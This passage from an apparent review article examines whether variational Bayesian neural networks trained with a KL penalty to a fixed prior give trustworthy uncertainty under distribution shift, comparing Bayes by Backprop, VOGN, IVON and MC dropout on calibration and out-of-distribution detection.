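# Variational Training with a KL Penalty to a Fixed Prior: Is Its Uncertainty Trustworthy under Distribution Shift?

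## The variational objective, the prior and distribution shift

Variational Bayesian deep learning trains neural networks in which each weight, or each switch that turns part of the network on or off, has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Training adjusts these distributions so that networks drawn from them fit the data, with a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for moving away from a distribution chosen in advance, the prior. Researchers developed the method partly to prevent overfitting and partly to obtain predictions with usable uncertainty estimates. They have long disputed whether those estimates remain usable when the inputs in use differ from the training inputs.

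An ordinary image classifier also assigns a probability to each class, and practitioners read the largest as its confidence. A classifier might correctly label a sharp photograph of a frog with probability 0.99, then label a blurred version a cat, still with probability 0.99. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how much confidence and accuracy differ on corrupted images. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested it on 80 corrupted versions of the test set (16 kinds of distortion at five intensities each). On the median version, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 12.7 percentage points. On a quarter of the versions, the difference was 28.8 points or more.

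### Weights as random quantities

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights, the numbers by which a network multiplies and combines its inputs. Many other settings would fit the training data about as well, and they need not agree about an input that resembles nothing in those data. A Bayesian neural network keeps all of them in play, each in proportion to its plausibility. It starts from the prior p(w), a distribution over weights w that holds before any data arrive, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

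p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Here D is the training data. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training labels. The evidence p(D) is that likelihood averaged over the prior. The result, p(w | D), is the posterior.

Prediction then means averaging over the posterior. In practice, one draws several weight settings, runs the input through the network once with each, and averages the resulting probabilities, as *Variational Inference to Measure Model Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Posch, Steinbrener and Pilz, 2019) describes. If three draws give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as if all three gave 0.5. In the first case the draws disagree, which is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, and more data could settle which network is right. In the second case all three draws give the same probability, which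 suggests that the picture itself is ambiguous and that more data would not help.

The evidence is an integral over all possible weight settings, and nobody can compute it for a network of practical size, which may have millions of weights. Variational inference therefore replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w) and adjusts that distribution's parameters during training.

### The evidence lower bound

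The usual aim is to bring q as close as possible to the posterior in KL divergence. For two distributions q and p this is the average of ln q(w) − ln p(w) over weights drawn from q; it is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise. The derivation in Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, takes only a few lines. Writing E_q for an average over draws from q, one begins with

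KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = E_q[ln q(w) − ln p(w | D)]

By Bayes' rule, ln p(w | D) equals ln p(D | w) + ln p(w) − ln p(D). Substituting this and collecting terms gives

KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = KL(q ‖ p(w)) − E_q[ln p(D | w)] + ln p(D)

The last term does not depend on q. Minimising the divergence from the unknown posterior is therefore the same as maximising a quantity that involves only known ingredients:

ELBO(q) = E_q[ln p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

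This is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It equals ln p(D) minus the divergence from q to the posterior, so it never exceeds ln p(D) and equals it only when q is the exact posterior, as *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) notes. A low ELBO can thus mean that q approximates the posterior poorly or that the model and its prior suit the data badly, and the ELBO alone does not distinguish these cases.

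The objective has two terms, neither of which contains a test input. The first, the fit term, is high when networks drawn from q give high probability to the training labels. On its own, it would shrink q onto the best-fitting weights. The second term penalizes q for differing from the prior in location or width. Because the fit term is a sum over training examples, it grows with the data set while the penalty does not, so the prior loses influence over any weight that many examples constrain. Some weights have no effect on the training predictions, so the fit term is flat in them. If q treats the weights as independent, the best q for these weights is the prior.

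For Gaussian distributions the penalty has a closed form. If q gives a weight mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the prior has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, then

KL = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − 1/2

If a single weight has prior N(0, 1) and training moves it to N(0.5, 0.1²), the penalty is ln 10 + (0.01 + 0.25)/2 − 0.5, or about 1.93 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Most of this penalty comes from reducing the standard deviation to 0.1. Moving the mean to 0.5 while leaving the standard deviation at 1 would give a penalty of only 0.125 nats.

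A million weights in the state just described would incur a KL penalty of about 1.93 million nats. On 45,000 training images in ten classes, even a perfect fit improves the log-likelihood over uniform guessing by only 45,000 × ln 10, or roughly 104,000 nats. With this prior, therefore, most weights of a large network cannot be this precise at the objective's optimum. The experiments in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the networks with the best variational bounds were small and classified test images less accurately than networks trained in the ordinary way.

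Computing the fit term requires sampling because the average over q has no closed form for a neural network. Gradients cannot pass through a plain random draw to μ and σ. Reparameterisation solves this by drawing ε from N(0, 1) and setting w = μ + σε. The randomness is then in ε, and w is a differentiable function of μ and σ, so standard backpropagation applies. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, a draw of ε = 1.2 gives w = 0.62. If a larger w would improve the fit, the gradient raises μ, and it also raises σ because ε is positive. With a negative ε, it would lower σ. Posch and colleagues use one fresh draw per training step. When a step uses only m of the n training examples, they multiply the penalty by m/n so that it does not count too heavily. This scaling leaves the objective unchanged, whereas a deliberate KL weight changes it.

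The most common prior is an independent Gaussian for each weight, with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ₀ throughout. The KL penalty on the mean μ of a weight's approximate posterior is then μ²/(2σ₀²), so *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes the KL term as a form of weight decay, the standard way to keep weights small in ordinary training. This prior is used more for convenience than because anyone knows what good weights look like.

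The method began in 1993 with Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, which argued that a network generalises well if its weights hold much less information than the training outputs. They added Gaussian noise to the weights and adapted the noise level to balance squared error against the information in the weights. According to *Fast Adaptive Weight Noise* (2015), they learned the prior from the data like any other parameter rather than fixing it. Graves's *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011) gave each weight its own mean and variance, and presented the loss as the number of bits needed to send the network's errors plus the number needed to send its weights. His method applied to any model with a differentiable log-loss, whereas earlier variational methods had worked only for very simple architectures.

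Blundell and colleagues, who call their version Bayes by Backprop, tried learning the prior's parameters and got worse results. They argue that because the prior has far fewer parameters than q, it quickly adapts to the poor weights at the start of training and then makes it harder for q to move away from them. They fixed the prior instead.

### What can shift

We can describe how data are generated with two distributions, p(x) over inputs x and p(y | x) over labels y given x. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) defines covariate shift as a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same.

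The tests cover two kinds of distribution shift. In corruption, a generic transformation such as noise, blur or fog is applied to images collected in the same way as the training set, and the correct labels stay the same. In domain shift, the inputs come from a different but related source. For example, a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST might be tested on photographs of house numbers from SVHN, or a network trained on CIFAR-10 might be tested on STL-10, another set of natural images that shares nine of its classes.

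An uncertainty estimate that depends only on the old training data and the new input cannot detect a change in how labels relate to inputs, whatever its prior or variational family. For example, if a hospital adopts a stricter definition of a disease, a scan that counted as positive last year may count as negative now, even though the inputs may look exactly as before.

Other inputs belong to none of the available classes, as when a CIFAR-10 classifier, trained on animals and vehicles, receives a picture of a house number. Ovadia and colleagues treat these fully out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs separately from shifted ones. Accuracy and calibration are meaningless without a correct label, so we can only check whether the network's uncertainty rises.

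### What "trustworthy" can mean

A user may want probabilities that match frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To be calibrated under shift, a network must meet this standard on the shifted inputs, so its confidence must fall as much as its accuracy does.

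Another user may want a warning when an input is unfamiliar, which is the task of OOD detection. Low confidence alone is an imperfect sign of this, because familiar inputs can also be ambiguous, such as a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7.

A hospital that passes a classifier's doubtful cases to a doctor needs the predictions most likely to be wrong to come first in the queue. Only the order of the confidences matters for this, so halving every confidence would ruin the calibration but leave the queue unchanged. A classifier can also be well calibrated but useless for ranking. Ovadia and colleagues observe that a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Such a classifier cannot rank cases because it gives them all the same confidence.

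The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Suppose that, of 100 predictions, 60 have confidence 0.9 and 48 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.8. The other 40 have confidence 0.6 and 26 are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The first bin is overconfident and the second underconfident, and both gaps add to the ECE. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and a classifier that always predicts the class frequencies gets a perfect score.

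Log-likelihood and the Brier score do not have that loophole, because both are proper scoring rules. A forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, averaged over the test set. Many papers report its negative, for which lower is better. A probability of 0.8 on the correct label gives a negative log-likelihood of 0.22 nats and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. The Brier score penalizes such mistakes less heavily. It sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so it cannot exceed 2 (some authors then divide by the number of classes). A forecast of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.14 if the first class is correct and 1.34 if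 the third is. The Brier score is also not very sensitive to the probabilities of rare events.

The usual measure for detection and ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. If familiar inputs score 0.1 and 0.4 and unfamiliar ones score 0.3 and 0.8, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. To measure ranking by risk, the same calculation uses wrong predictions in place of unfamiliar inputs and right predictions in place of familiar ones. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a model can have a high AUROC even when its probabilities are badly wrong.

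Accuracy under shift is a different quantity from all of these, though the literature often conflates them. Izmailov and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 images under the heaviest pixelation, a Bayesian network was right 44% of the time and a conventionally trained network 69%. This is a serious failure of prediction, but accuracy alone does not determine calibration. A network that is right 44% of the time may be perfectly calibrated if its average confidence is also 44%, while one that is right 69% of the time with an average confidence of 95% is overconfident. Log-likelihood and the Brier score depend on both accuracy and calibration, so either can improve because the predictions are better, even if the network's confidence is no better a guide to when they fail.

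### The methods for comparison

Four other methods serve as baselines for variational training. One is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, the single weight setting with the highest posterior density. With a Gaussian prior, finding it is ordinary training with weight decay, which produces what most people mean by a standard network.

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. The computing and storage required grow in proportion to the number of networks.

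Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples from the posterior without a variational family. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape where more probable weights lie lower. It gives the particle a random push, uses gradients to follow its motion, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the distribution of samples match the posterior in the long run. Running HMC for that long takes a lot of compute. Izmailov and colleagues needed several hours on eight graphics processors for networks of about five layers, and ran a single chain of 100 iterations. HMC is the closest available substitute for the exact posterior, but it is still an approximation.

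Temperature scaling adjusts a trained network's output without changing the network. It divides the logits, the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities, by a single number T, chosen to maximise the likelihood of held-out data. Logits of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.88; with T = 2 this falls to 0.73. The order of the classes does not change, so neither does accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph collection with 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. They assumed that the held-out and test data come from the same distribution, which is not true under distribution shift. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also uses temperature scaling to compare models, examining them before and after it, because a general tendency to over- or underconfidence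 can hide other differences between them.

### Five views and three questions

Researchers who accept most of the above still disagree about what to conclude from it. Some think the variational objective is sound and its disappointing results come from poor optimisation, so careful initial values and better training algorithms would produce the uncertainty that the theory predicts. Others would put the distribution on masks that randomly switch off parts of the network, and argue that this captures most of the useful uncertainty with a fraction of the computation.

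A third group blames the approximating distribution, q. The common mean-field family treats the weights as independent and so cannot represent how they compensate for one another, which means q may be a poor approximation to a good posterior. Critics of the fixed prior think that even the exact posterior would mislead when a shifted input makes predictions depend on directions in weight space that the training data leave undetermined, because the prior determines the posterior in those directions. A final group would weaken or drop the KL penalty, citing "cold posteriors", which are more concentrated than Bayes' rule prescribes and often predict better.

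These positions conflict in practice. If the exact posterior is unreliable under shift, better optimisation and a richer q bring a network closer to the wrong target.

They disagree on three questions. The first is whether a posterior learned on one data distribution can describe uncertainty on another, or only the uncertainty left by the training data. The second is whether variational methods beat simpler ones, such as deep ensembles and temperature scaling, on shifted test data. The third is whether the answer changes for large pretrained models, which have already seen many kinds of inputs and in which the posterior may cover only a small part of the weights.

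## The case that the objective works when optimised well

Defenders of standard variational training start from the fact that, within any chosen family, raising the evidence lower bound brings q closer to the posterior. They blame any poor uncertainty estimates from early variational networks on training algorithms that were borrowed from ordinary networks and never got close to the optimum. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* and offer an optimiser, IVON, as the remedy. They point out that several popular Bayesian methods avoid the difficulty by minimising the ordinary training loss instead of the variational one.

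### Bayes by Backprop

The usual example of the older approach is Bayes by Backprop. Blundell and colleagues give each weight two trainable numbers, μ and ρ, and set σ = ln(1 + e^ρ), which is positive whatever the value of ρ. One training step runs as follows:

1. Draw the weights by reparameterisation, w = μ + σε.
2. Compute f = ln q(w) − ln p(w) − ln p(D | w), an estimate of the negative ELBO from a single draw.
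3. Find the gradient of f with respect to w by ordinary backpropagation.
4. Change μ according to that gradient, plus the direct effect of μ on f.
5. Change ρ according to the same gradient multiplied by ε/(1 + e^(−ρ)), plus the direct effect of ρ on f.

The method doubles the number of parameters, and each iteration took about twice as long as with dropout, which trains a single network while randomly switching off units.

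Step 2 estimates the KL penalty from the sampled weights, although a closed form exists for Gaussians. This allowed Blundell and colleagues to use a prior for which the penalty has no closed form, a mixture of a wide Gaussian and a very narrow one, both centred on zero. On MNIST, networks with a plain Gaussian prior misclassified between 1.82% and 2.04% of test digits, no better than ordinary training without regularisation (1.83% to 1.88%). With the mixture prior, the error fell to between 1.32% and 1.36%, about the same as the best dropout networks.

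These figures measure accuracy on familiar digits. The evidence on uncertainty comes from two other experiments, neither of which includes a measure of calibration. In the first, the researchers fitted networks to noisy points from a wavy one-dimensional curve and plotted the predictions beyond the range of the data. The ordinary network's predictions followed one continuation of the curve with almost no spread. With weights drawn from q, the interquartile range of the predictions widened with distance from the training points. This is desirable under shift, but the plot covers only one small problem.

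The second experiment tested whether the uncertainty helps an agent decide whether to eat a mushroom, given its features. Eating an edible mushroom earns 5 points. Eating a poisonous one loses 35 points half the time and earns 5 otherwise, an expected loss of 15. Refusing earns nothing, and the agent does not learn what eating would have earned. The Bayesian agent drew weights from q, used them to predict each action's reward, and took the action with the higher prediction, so it experimented more when the draws disagreed. It soon made almost no mistakes. An agent that always took the action with the higher predicted reward, without sampling weights, ate nothing for about the first 1,000 steps. One that acted at random 5% of the time kept losing points on needless experiments. The weight uncertainty was informative enough to guide exploration, though all the mushrooms came from one data set.

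### Why training stalls on larger networks

The main difficulty is learning σ. For example, the loss might have slope 0.2 at a weight's mean and curvature 4 (the rate at which the slope changes), with σ = 0.01. A draw with ε = 1 then gives a gradient of 0.2 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.24, and a draw with ε = −1 gives 0.16. Bayes by Backprop multiplies these by ε to estimate the loss's gradient with respect to σ, giving 0.24 and −0.16. Their average, 0.04, is the useful signal, but each draw differs from it by 0.2. The signal is proportional to σ and the scatter is not, so the signal becomes harder to detect as q narrows. In a real network, noise in millions of other weights adds to the scatter. A larger minibatch does not remove this scatter if all the examples share one draw of the weights, as they do in the usual implementation.

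The second obstacle is that plain gradient descent treats a step of 0.1 in μ or σ as the same distance everywhere, but the step's effect on the distribution depends on σ. Moving a Gaussian's mean by 0.1 changes the distribution by 0.005 nats of KL divergence if σ is 1 and by 50 nats if σ is 0.01. A learning rate that is safe for weights with narrow distributions is therefore far too small for those with wide ones.

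In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019) trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Bayes by Backprop needed 800 passes through the data to reach 64.6% accuracy, while Adam, the standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, reached 67.7% in 210. They could not train any of their larger networks with Bayes by Backprop.

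### Natural gradients and VOGN

Natural-gradient methods measure a step by how much it changes the distribution q. They multiply the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive q is to each of its parameters. For the mean of a Gaussian, the Fisher information is 1/σ², so the natural-gradient step is σ² times the ordinary one, which makes it shorter for narrow weights than for wide ones. The 2018 paper *Fast yet Simple Natural-Gradient Descent for Variational Inference in Complex Models* says these methods can converge quickly because they use the geometry of the problem in this way.

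Natural-gradient steps for σ need the curvature of the loss, which takes too much computation to calculate exactly for a large network. VOGN (Variational Online Gauss-Newton), the method that Osawa and colleagues used, instead squares the gradient of each training example and averages the results. Adam keeps a superficially similar quantity but averages the gradients before squaring. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1, Adam's version gives 0 and VOGN's gives 1. The two examples pull the weight strongly in opposite directions, so it is well determined, and only VOGN's value reflects this. VOGN requires extra computation to obtain a gradient for every example.

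Because VOGN is similar in form to Adam, Osawa and colleagues could add standard deep learning techniques such as momentum, batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers) and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies). They used 128 graphics processors to train ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. VOGN reached 67.4% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for Adam and 67.8% for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Its ECE was 2.9%, less than half that of Adam or SGD. Each pass through the data took 76 seconds with VOGN and 44 seconds with Adam or SGD. On CIFAR-10, training the same architecture took more than four times as long with VOGN as with Adam.

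### How IVON gets a variance from curvature

IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) removes most of this extra cost. To see what it computes, suppose again that the average loss per example has curvature h in some weight. Random noise of standard deviation σ then raises the average loss by hσ²/2. With N examples and a zero-mean Gaussian prior of variance 1/s₀, the parts of the negative ELBO that depend on σ are

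N h σ²/2 + s₀ σ²/2 − ln σ

The minimum is at 1/σ² = N h + s₀. With δ = s₀/N, this gives σ = 1/√(N(h + δ)). A weight therefore gets a narrow distribution if the loss curves sharply along it.

In Shen and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 runs, N is 50,000 and δ is 0.0002, so the prior has a standard deviation of 0.316. At the optimum, a weight with curvature 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.0063, and a weight with zero curvature should keep the prior's standard deviation of 0.316.

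The algorithm estimates h from the same gradient that it uses for the mean. It draws weights θ from q, which has mean m and standard deviation σ, computes the minibatch gradient ĝ at θ, and forms

ĥ = ĝ (θ − m)/σ²

In the example with slope 0.2, curvature 4 and σ = 0.01, the two draws give ĥ = 24 and ĥ = −16. The average is 4, the correct curvature, but a single value can be wildly wrong or negative, and a negative curvature could produce an impossible variance. IVON therefore changes its running estimate very slowly and adds a correction that keeps it positive:

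g ← β₁ g + (1 − β₁) ĝ

h ← β₂ h + (1 − β₂) ĥ + ½ (1 − β₂)² (h − ĥ)²/(h + δ)

m ← m − α (ḡ + δm)/(h + δ)

σ ← 1/√(λ(h + δ))

Here α is the learning rate, ḡ is g corrected for having started at zero, and λ is normally the number of training examples. With β₂ = 0.99999, the setting for the CIFAR runs, h averages over roughly the last 100,000 steps. This averaging is the main difference from Bayes by Backprop, where each noisy estimate affects σ immediately. The update for m is the natural-gradient step, since multiplying N(ḡ + δm) by σ² gives (ḡ + δm)/(h + δ).

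When Shen and colleagues replaced IVON's curvature estimate ĥ with the squared minibatch gradient, as in Adam, the ECE on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.9% to 7.0%. VOGN's estimate did about as well as IVON's but used almost 80% more memory.

Training with IVON takes about as long as with ordinary optimisers, or somewhat longer. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, took 0.38 hours to train with IVON, AdamW (a common variant of Adam) or SGD, and 0.68 hours with VOGN. For two language models of 125 million and 355 million weights, IVON took 23% and 19% longer than AdamW. Prediction adds more computation than training does, because Shen and colleagues average 64 draws from q for each prediction.

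### Results on familiar data

On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with IVON to 77.5% accuracy and an ECE of 2.2%. SGD reached 76.6% accuracy with an ECE of 3.8%, and AdamW reached 75.2% with an ECE of 6.6%. SGD is the more informative baseline because AdamW overfitted badly on their smaller data sets. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, IVON and SGD had similar accuracy (75.1% and 74.5%), but the ECE was 2.1% with IVON and 11.3% with SGD. Using only IVON's mean weights m gave an ECE of 15.2%, so the improvement came from averaging over q. The pattern has exceptions, such as ResNet-20 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where the ECE was 6.0% with IVON and 2.0% with SGD, and averaging made calibration worse.

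The best evidence that optimisation was the obstacle is a comparison of Bayes by Backprop and IVON on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20. Shen and colleagues trained both with the same kind of q, weight decay and initial distribution, and with the KL weight that Bayes' rule prescribes. Bayes by Backprop reached 91.1% accuracy with an ECE of 5.3%, while IVON reached 92.7% with an ECE of 0.8%. Since the two runs share an objective, the difference must come from how they optimise it. The initial distribution suited IVON, which may have widened the gap.

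An earlier version of IVON also won both tracks of a 2021 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The organisers scored entries on how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior computed on hundreds of specialised processors. This tests the theory more directly than calibration does. However, the winning entry combined five separately trained Gaussians, so its success was partly due to a richer q.

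Later work has confirmed the calibration result but made it look less distinctive. In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with IVON, an optimiser that one of them had also worked on. Their mean network had an ECE of 3.5%, the same as in the original experiments. Averaging four draws from q gave 1.6%, and temperature scaling, which fits a single number, gave 1.3%. Temperature scaling therefore calibrated the network on in-distribution images about as well as sampling did.

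The learned variances were more useful for deciding which predictions to trust. Wieczorek and colleagues measured the share of test images a classifier could label while keeping its error rate on those images at 1%. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the share was 51.9% after temperature scaling and 56.0% with four draws. Their own method, which passes means and variances through the layers in a single run, reached 56.9% with 2.6 times the computation of one draw. On ImageNet the three figures were nearly the same, at 23.5%, 23.0% and 23.8%.

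### Results on shifted and unfamiliar data

All of these successes are on test images from the same source as the training images. There is much less evidence under distribution shift, and it comes from smaller networks. Shen and colleagues tested performance under shift with a ResNet-20 of 272,000 weights trained on CIFAR-10, although their largest image classifier had 26 million weights and their largest language model had 773 million.

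The table gives their results for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers (SVHN) and from flower photographs (Flowers102), alongside each method's calibration on ordinary test images. MC dropout keeps switching off random units at test time and averages the predictions. SWAG fits a Gaussian to weights collected near the end of ordinary training.

| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, Flowers102 |
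|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 4.0% | 0.867 | 0.863 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 5.3% | 0.870 | 0.882 |
| MC dropout | 0.8% | 0.880 | 0.878 |
| SWAG | 2.4% | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| VOGN | 0.8% | 0.893 | 0.890 |
| IVON | 0.8% | 0.892 | 0.890 |

IVON improves on SGD by about 0.025 on both tests, and it improves on Bayes by Backprop by 0.022 on the first and 0.008 on the second. A better optimiser therefore helped with unfamiliar inputs, but far less than it helped calibration on familiar ones. SWAG, which does not optimise the ELBO, matches IVON to within the variation between runs. The comparison does not include deep ensembles, which had a better log-likelihood than a single IVON run on the ordinary test set.

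The same networks also classified corrupted CIFAR-10 images at five levels of severity. IVON did best when the corruption was mild. At high severity, SWAG clearly outperformed it, and IVON was comparable to the other Bayesian methods and still better than SGD. If the case for the objective rests on uncertainty under shift, these results weaken it, because IVON's advantage over other approximations disappears as the shift grows.

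The VOGN experiments are no more decisive. Osawa and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then tested it on images of house numbers and of indoor and outdoor scenes. VOGN's predictions were spread over many classes for these unfamiliar images and more concentrated for familiar ones, while Adam's were often confident for both. On LeNet-5, however, Adam and MC dropout also did well. The researchers concede that their detection metrics "do not provide a clear story across architectures."

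Mohan and Scaife (2025), who did not develop IVON, tested it on radio galaxies in *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies*. They found IVON better calibrated than Bayes by Backprop but worse at recognising images from a different telescope. So a better optimiser can improve calibration while making a model worse at recognising shifted data.

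### Which prior and KL weight the experiments used

The case is strongest if the good results come from the ELBO as Bayes' rule defines it. Blundell and colleagues kept the total KL penalty at full weight, but put about half of it on the first minibatch of each pass through the data. They kept their mixture prior fixed during training, after choosing its widths and proportions by performance on held-out digits.

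VOGN departs further from the original objective. Osawa and colleagues reasoned that cropping and mirroring enlarge the data set, so they multiplied N by 10 for CIFAR-10 and by 5 for ImageNet. Multiplying the fit term by 10 is equivalent to using a KL weight of 0.1. Bayes' rule for independent examples doesn't justify this, because a mirrored photograph is not independent of the original. They also tuned the prior's width and added a damping constant that keeps σ from growing too large.

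Shen and colleagues come closer to the rule. They generally set λ to the number of training examples, which gives the standard ELBO, and raise it mainly when adapting language models to very small data sets. Mohan and Scaife, by contrast, got their best results with λ at ten times the number of examples, which gives a cold posterior. Shen and colleagues base their prior on whatever weight decay works well in ordinary training. That implies a standard deviation of 0.316 on CIFAR-10 and 0.125 on ImageNet, values that reflect what gives good accuracy rather than a belief about which weights are plausible. In the method's favour, they tuned their CIFAR-10 settings on ResNet-20 and kept them for the other architectures and for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

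One of those settings, the initial value of the curvature estimate (h₀), is not part of the objective. If IVON reached the optimum of the ELBO, h₀ would affect only how long training took, but it also changed accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20. Accuracy was 86.7% and ECE was 10.2% with h₀ = 0.01, compared with 92.7% and 0.7% with h₀ = 0.5, and 92.3% and 3.3% with h₀ = 5. With h₀ = 0.001, the network did not learn. Shen and colleagues used 0.5.

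At the published settings, h may still depend on its starting value when training ends. The published runs lasted 200 passes of 1,000 steps each, and with the β₂ they used, h loses only one part in 100,000 of its old value per step. After 200,000 steps, about 13.5% of the starting value remains. For a weight that never affected the training loss, h would therefore fall from 0.5 to about 0.068, and σ would end near 0.017. The ELBO's optimal σ for that weight is the prior's width, 0.316, which is about 18 times larger. *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports that IVON tends to learn nearly identical variances for all weights, as one would expect if many of them still reflect a common starting value.

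This matters little on familiar images, where such weights have no influence. On a shifted input they can affect the predictions, and the draws from q will then disagree less than they would at the true optimum. The narrower q may even predict better there if the prior is a poor guide to those weights. But that improvement would come from the starting value and the limited training time, and optimising the same objective more thoroughly could make the predictions worse.

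## The case for distributions over masks

A variational distribution over weights needs a separate variance for every weight, and most of the difficulties IVON addresses come from estimating these millions of variances. Mask-based methods avoid this problem by training one value per weight and putting the randomness in masks that switch off or rescale whole units, channels or layers. A network has far fewer units than weights, and many networks already train with such masks to prevent overfitting, in which case a user only has to leave them on at test time. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, leaving the masks on gave the small classifier of Shen and colleagues the same ECE as IVON.

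### Dropout as variational inference

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, supplied the theory. Let M be the matrix of trained weights in a layer, and let z hold a 1 for each input unit that stays on and a 0 for each that drops out. The layer then uses the random matrix

W = M · diag(z), with each z_j equal to 1 with probability p

The variational distribution q is the distribution of W that results from randomly dropping units. Training adjusts M, while the user chooses the keep probability p. Dropping a unit sets all its outgoing weights to zero together, so unlike a mean-field Gaussian, q does not treat the weights as independent.

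The fit term of the ELBO is easy to estimate. Dropout training draws one mask for each training example and computes the usual loss, which gives an unbiased estimate.

The KL term needs an approximation. With true dropout, the weights leaving a unit take one of two exact values, the trained vector m or zero. Gal and Ghahramani replace each of these points with a narrow Gaussian of standard deviation σ. Suppose that the prior gives each weight a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/l, that K weights leave the unit, and that the two Gaussians hardly overlap. Then

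KL ≈ p l²‖m‖²/2 + (K/2)(l²σ² − 1 − ln(l²σ²)) − H(p)

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of the coin toss that decides whether the unit stays. If σ and p are fixed, only the first term depends on the trained weights, and it is a squared (L2) penalty. Maximising the approximate ELBO therefore means minimising the average dropout loss plus weight decay λ‖M‖², with

λ = p l²/(2Nτ)

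Here N is the number of training examples and τ is the inverse variance of the label noise, which Gal and Ghahramani set to 1 for classification.

The formula also gives the prior that a given weight decay implies. With 50,000 images, p = 0.9 and a weight decay of λ = 0.0005, the prior's standard deviation is 0.134. Doubling the data set without changing λ would narrow it to 0.095. A Bayesian prior stays fixed as data accumulate, so under the Bayesian interpretation the user must halve λ when the data set doubles.

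For regression, the predictive variance is the variance of the outputs over several forward passes, each with a newly sampled dropout mask, plus the noise variance 1/τ. The passes can run in parallel, and the method works with any network trained with dropout.

Gal and Ghahramani tested the method on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa, asking networks to extrapolate beyond the training period. With the masks off, a five-layer network confidently predicted an implausible value far from the data. Turning the masks on left the prediction implausible but put a wide spread around it. The spread was narrower for a network of tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, so they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make it easy to see. The test covered only extrapolation past the end of the data. Dropout can fail to show extra uncertainty between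 two clusters of data, which is a weakness of its approximating family.

### Objections to the KL term

The part of the KL that Gal and Ghahramani discard does not depend on M, but it grows without limit as σ shrinks. For a single weight with m = 2, p = 0.9 and l = 1, the KL is about 7.9 nats at σ = 0.001 and 14.8 nats at σ = 0.000001. Real dropout has σ = 0, which makes the KL infinite and the ELBO minus infinity for any weights, so the ELBO cannot be used to compare one set of weights with another.

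*Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018) sets out this objection and a reply to it. It shows that Gal and Ghahramani's remedies can be made rigorous as special cases of a class of limiting constructions that lead to a unique objective, the quasi-KL divergence. This justifies weight decay as a training objective, but removing an infinite constant means that the objective, unlike the ELBO, is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on ln p(D). The paper says that the quasi-KL needs further careful study.

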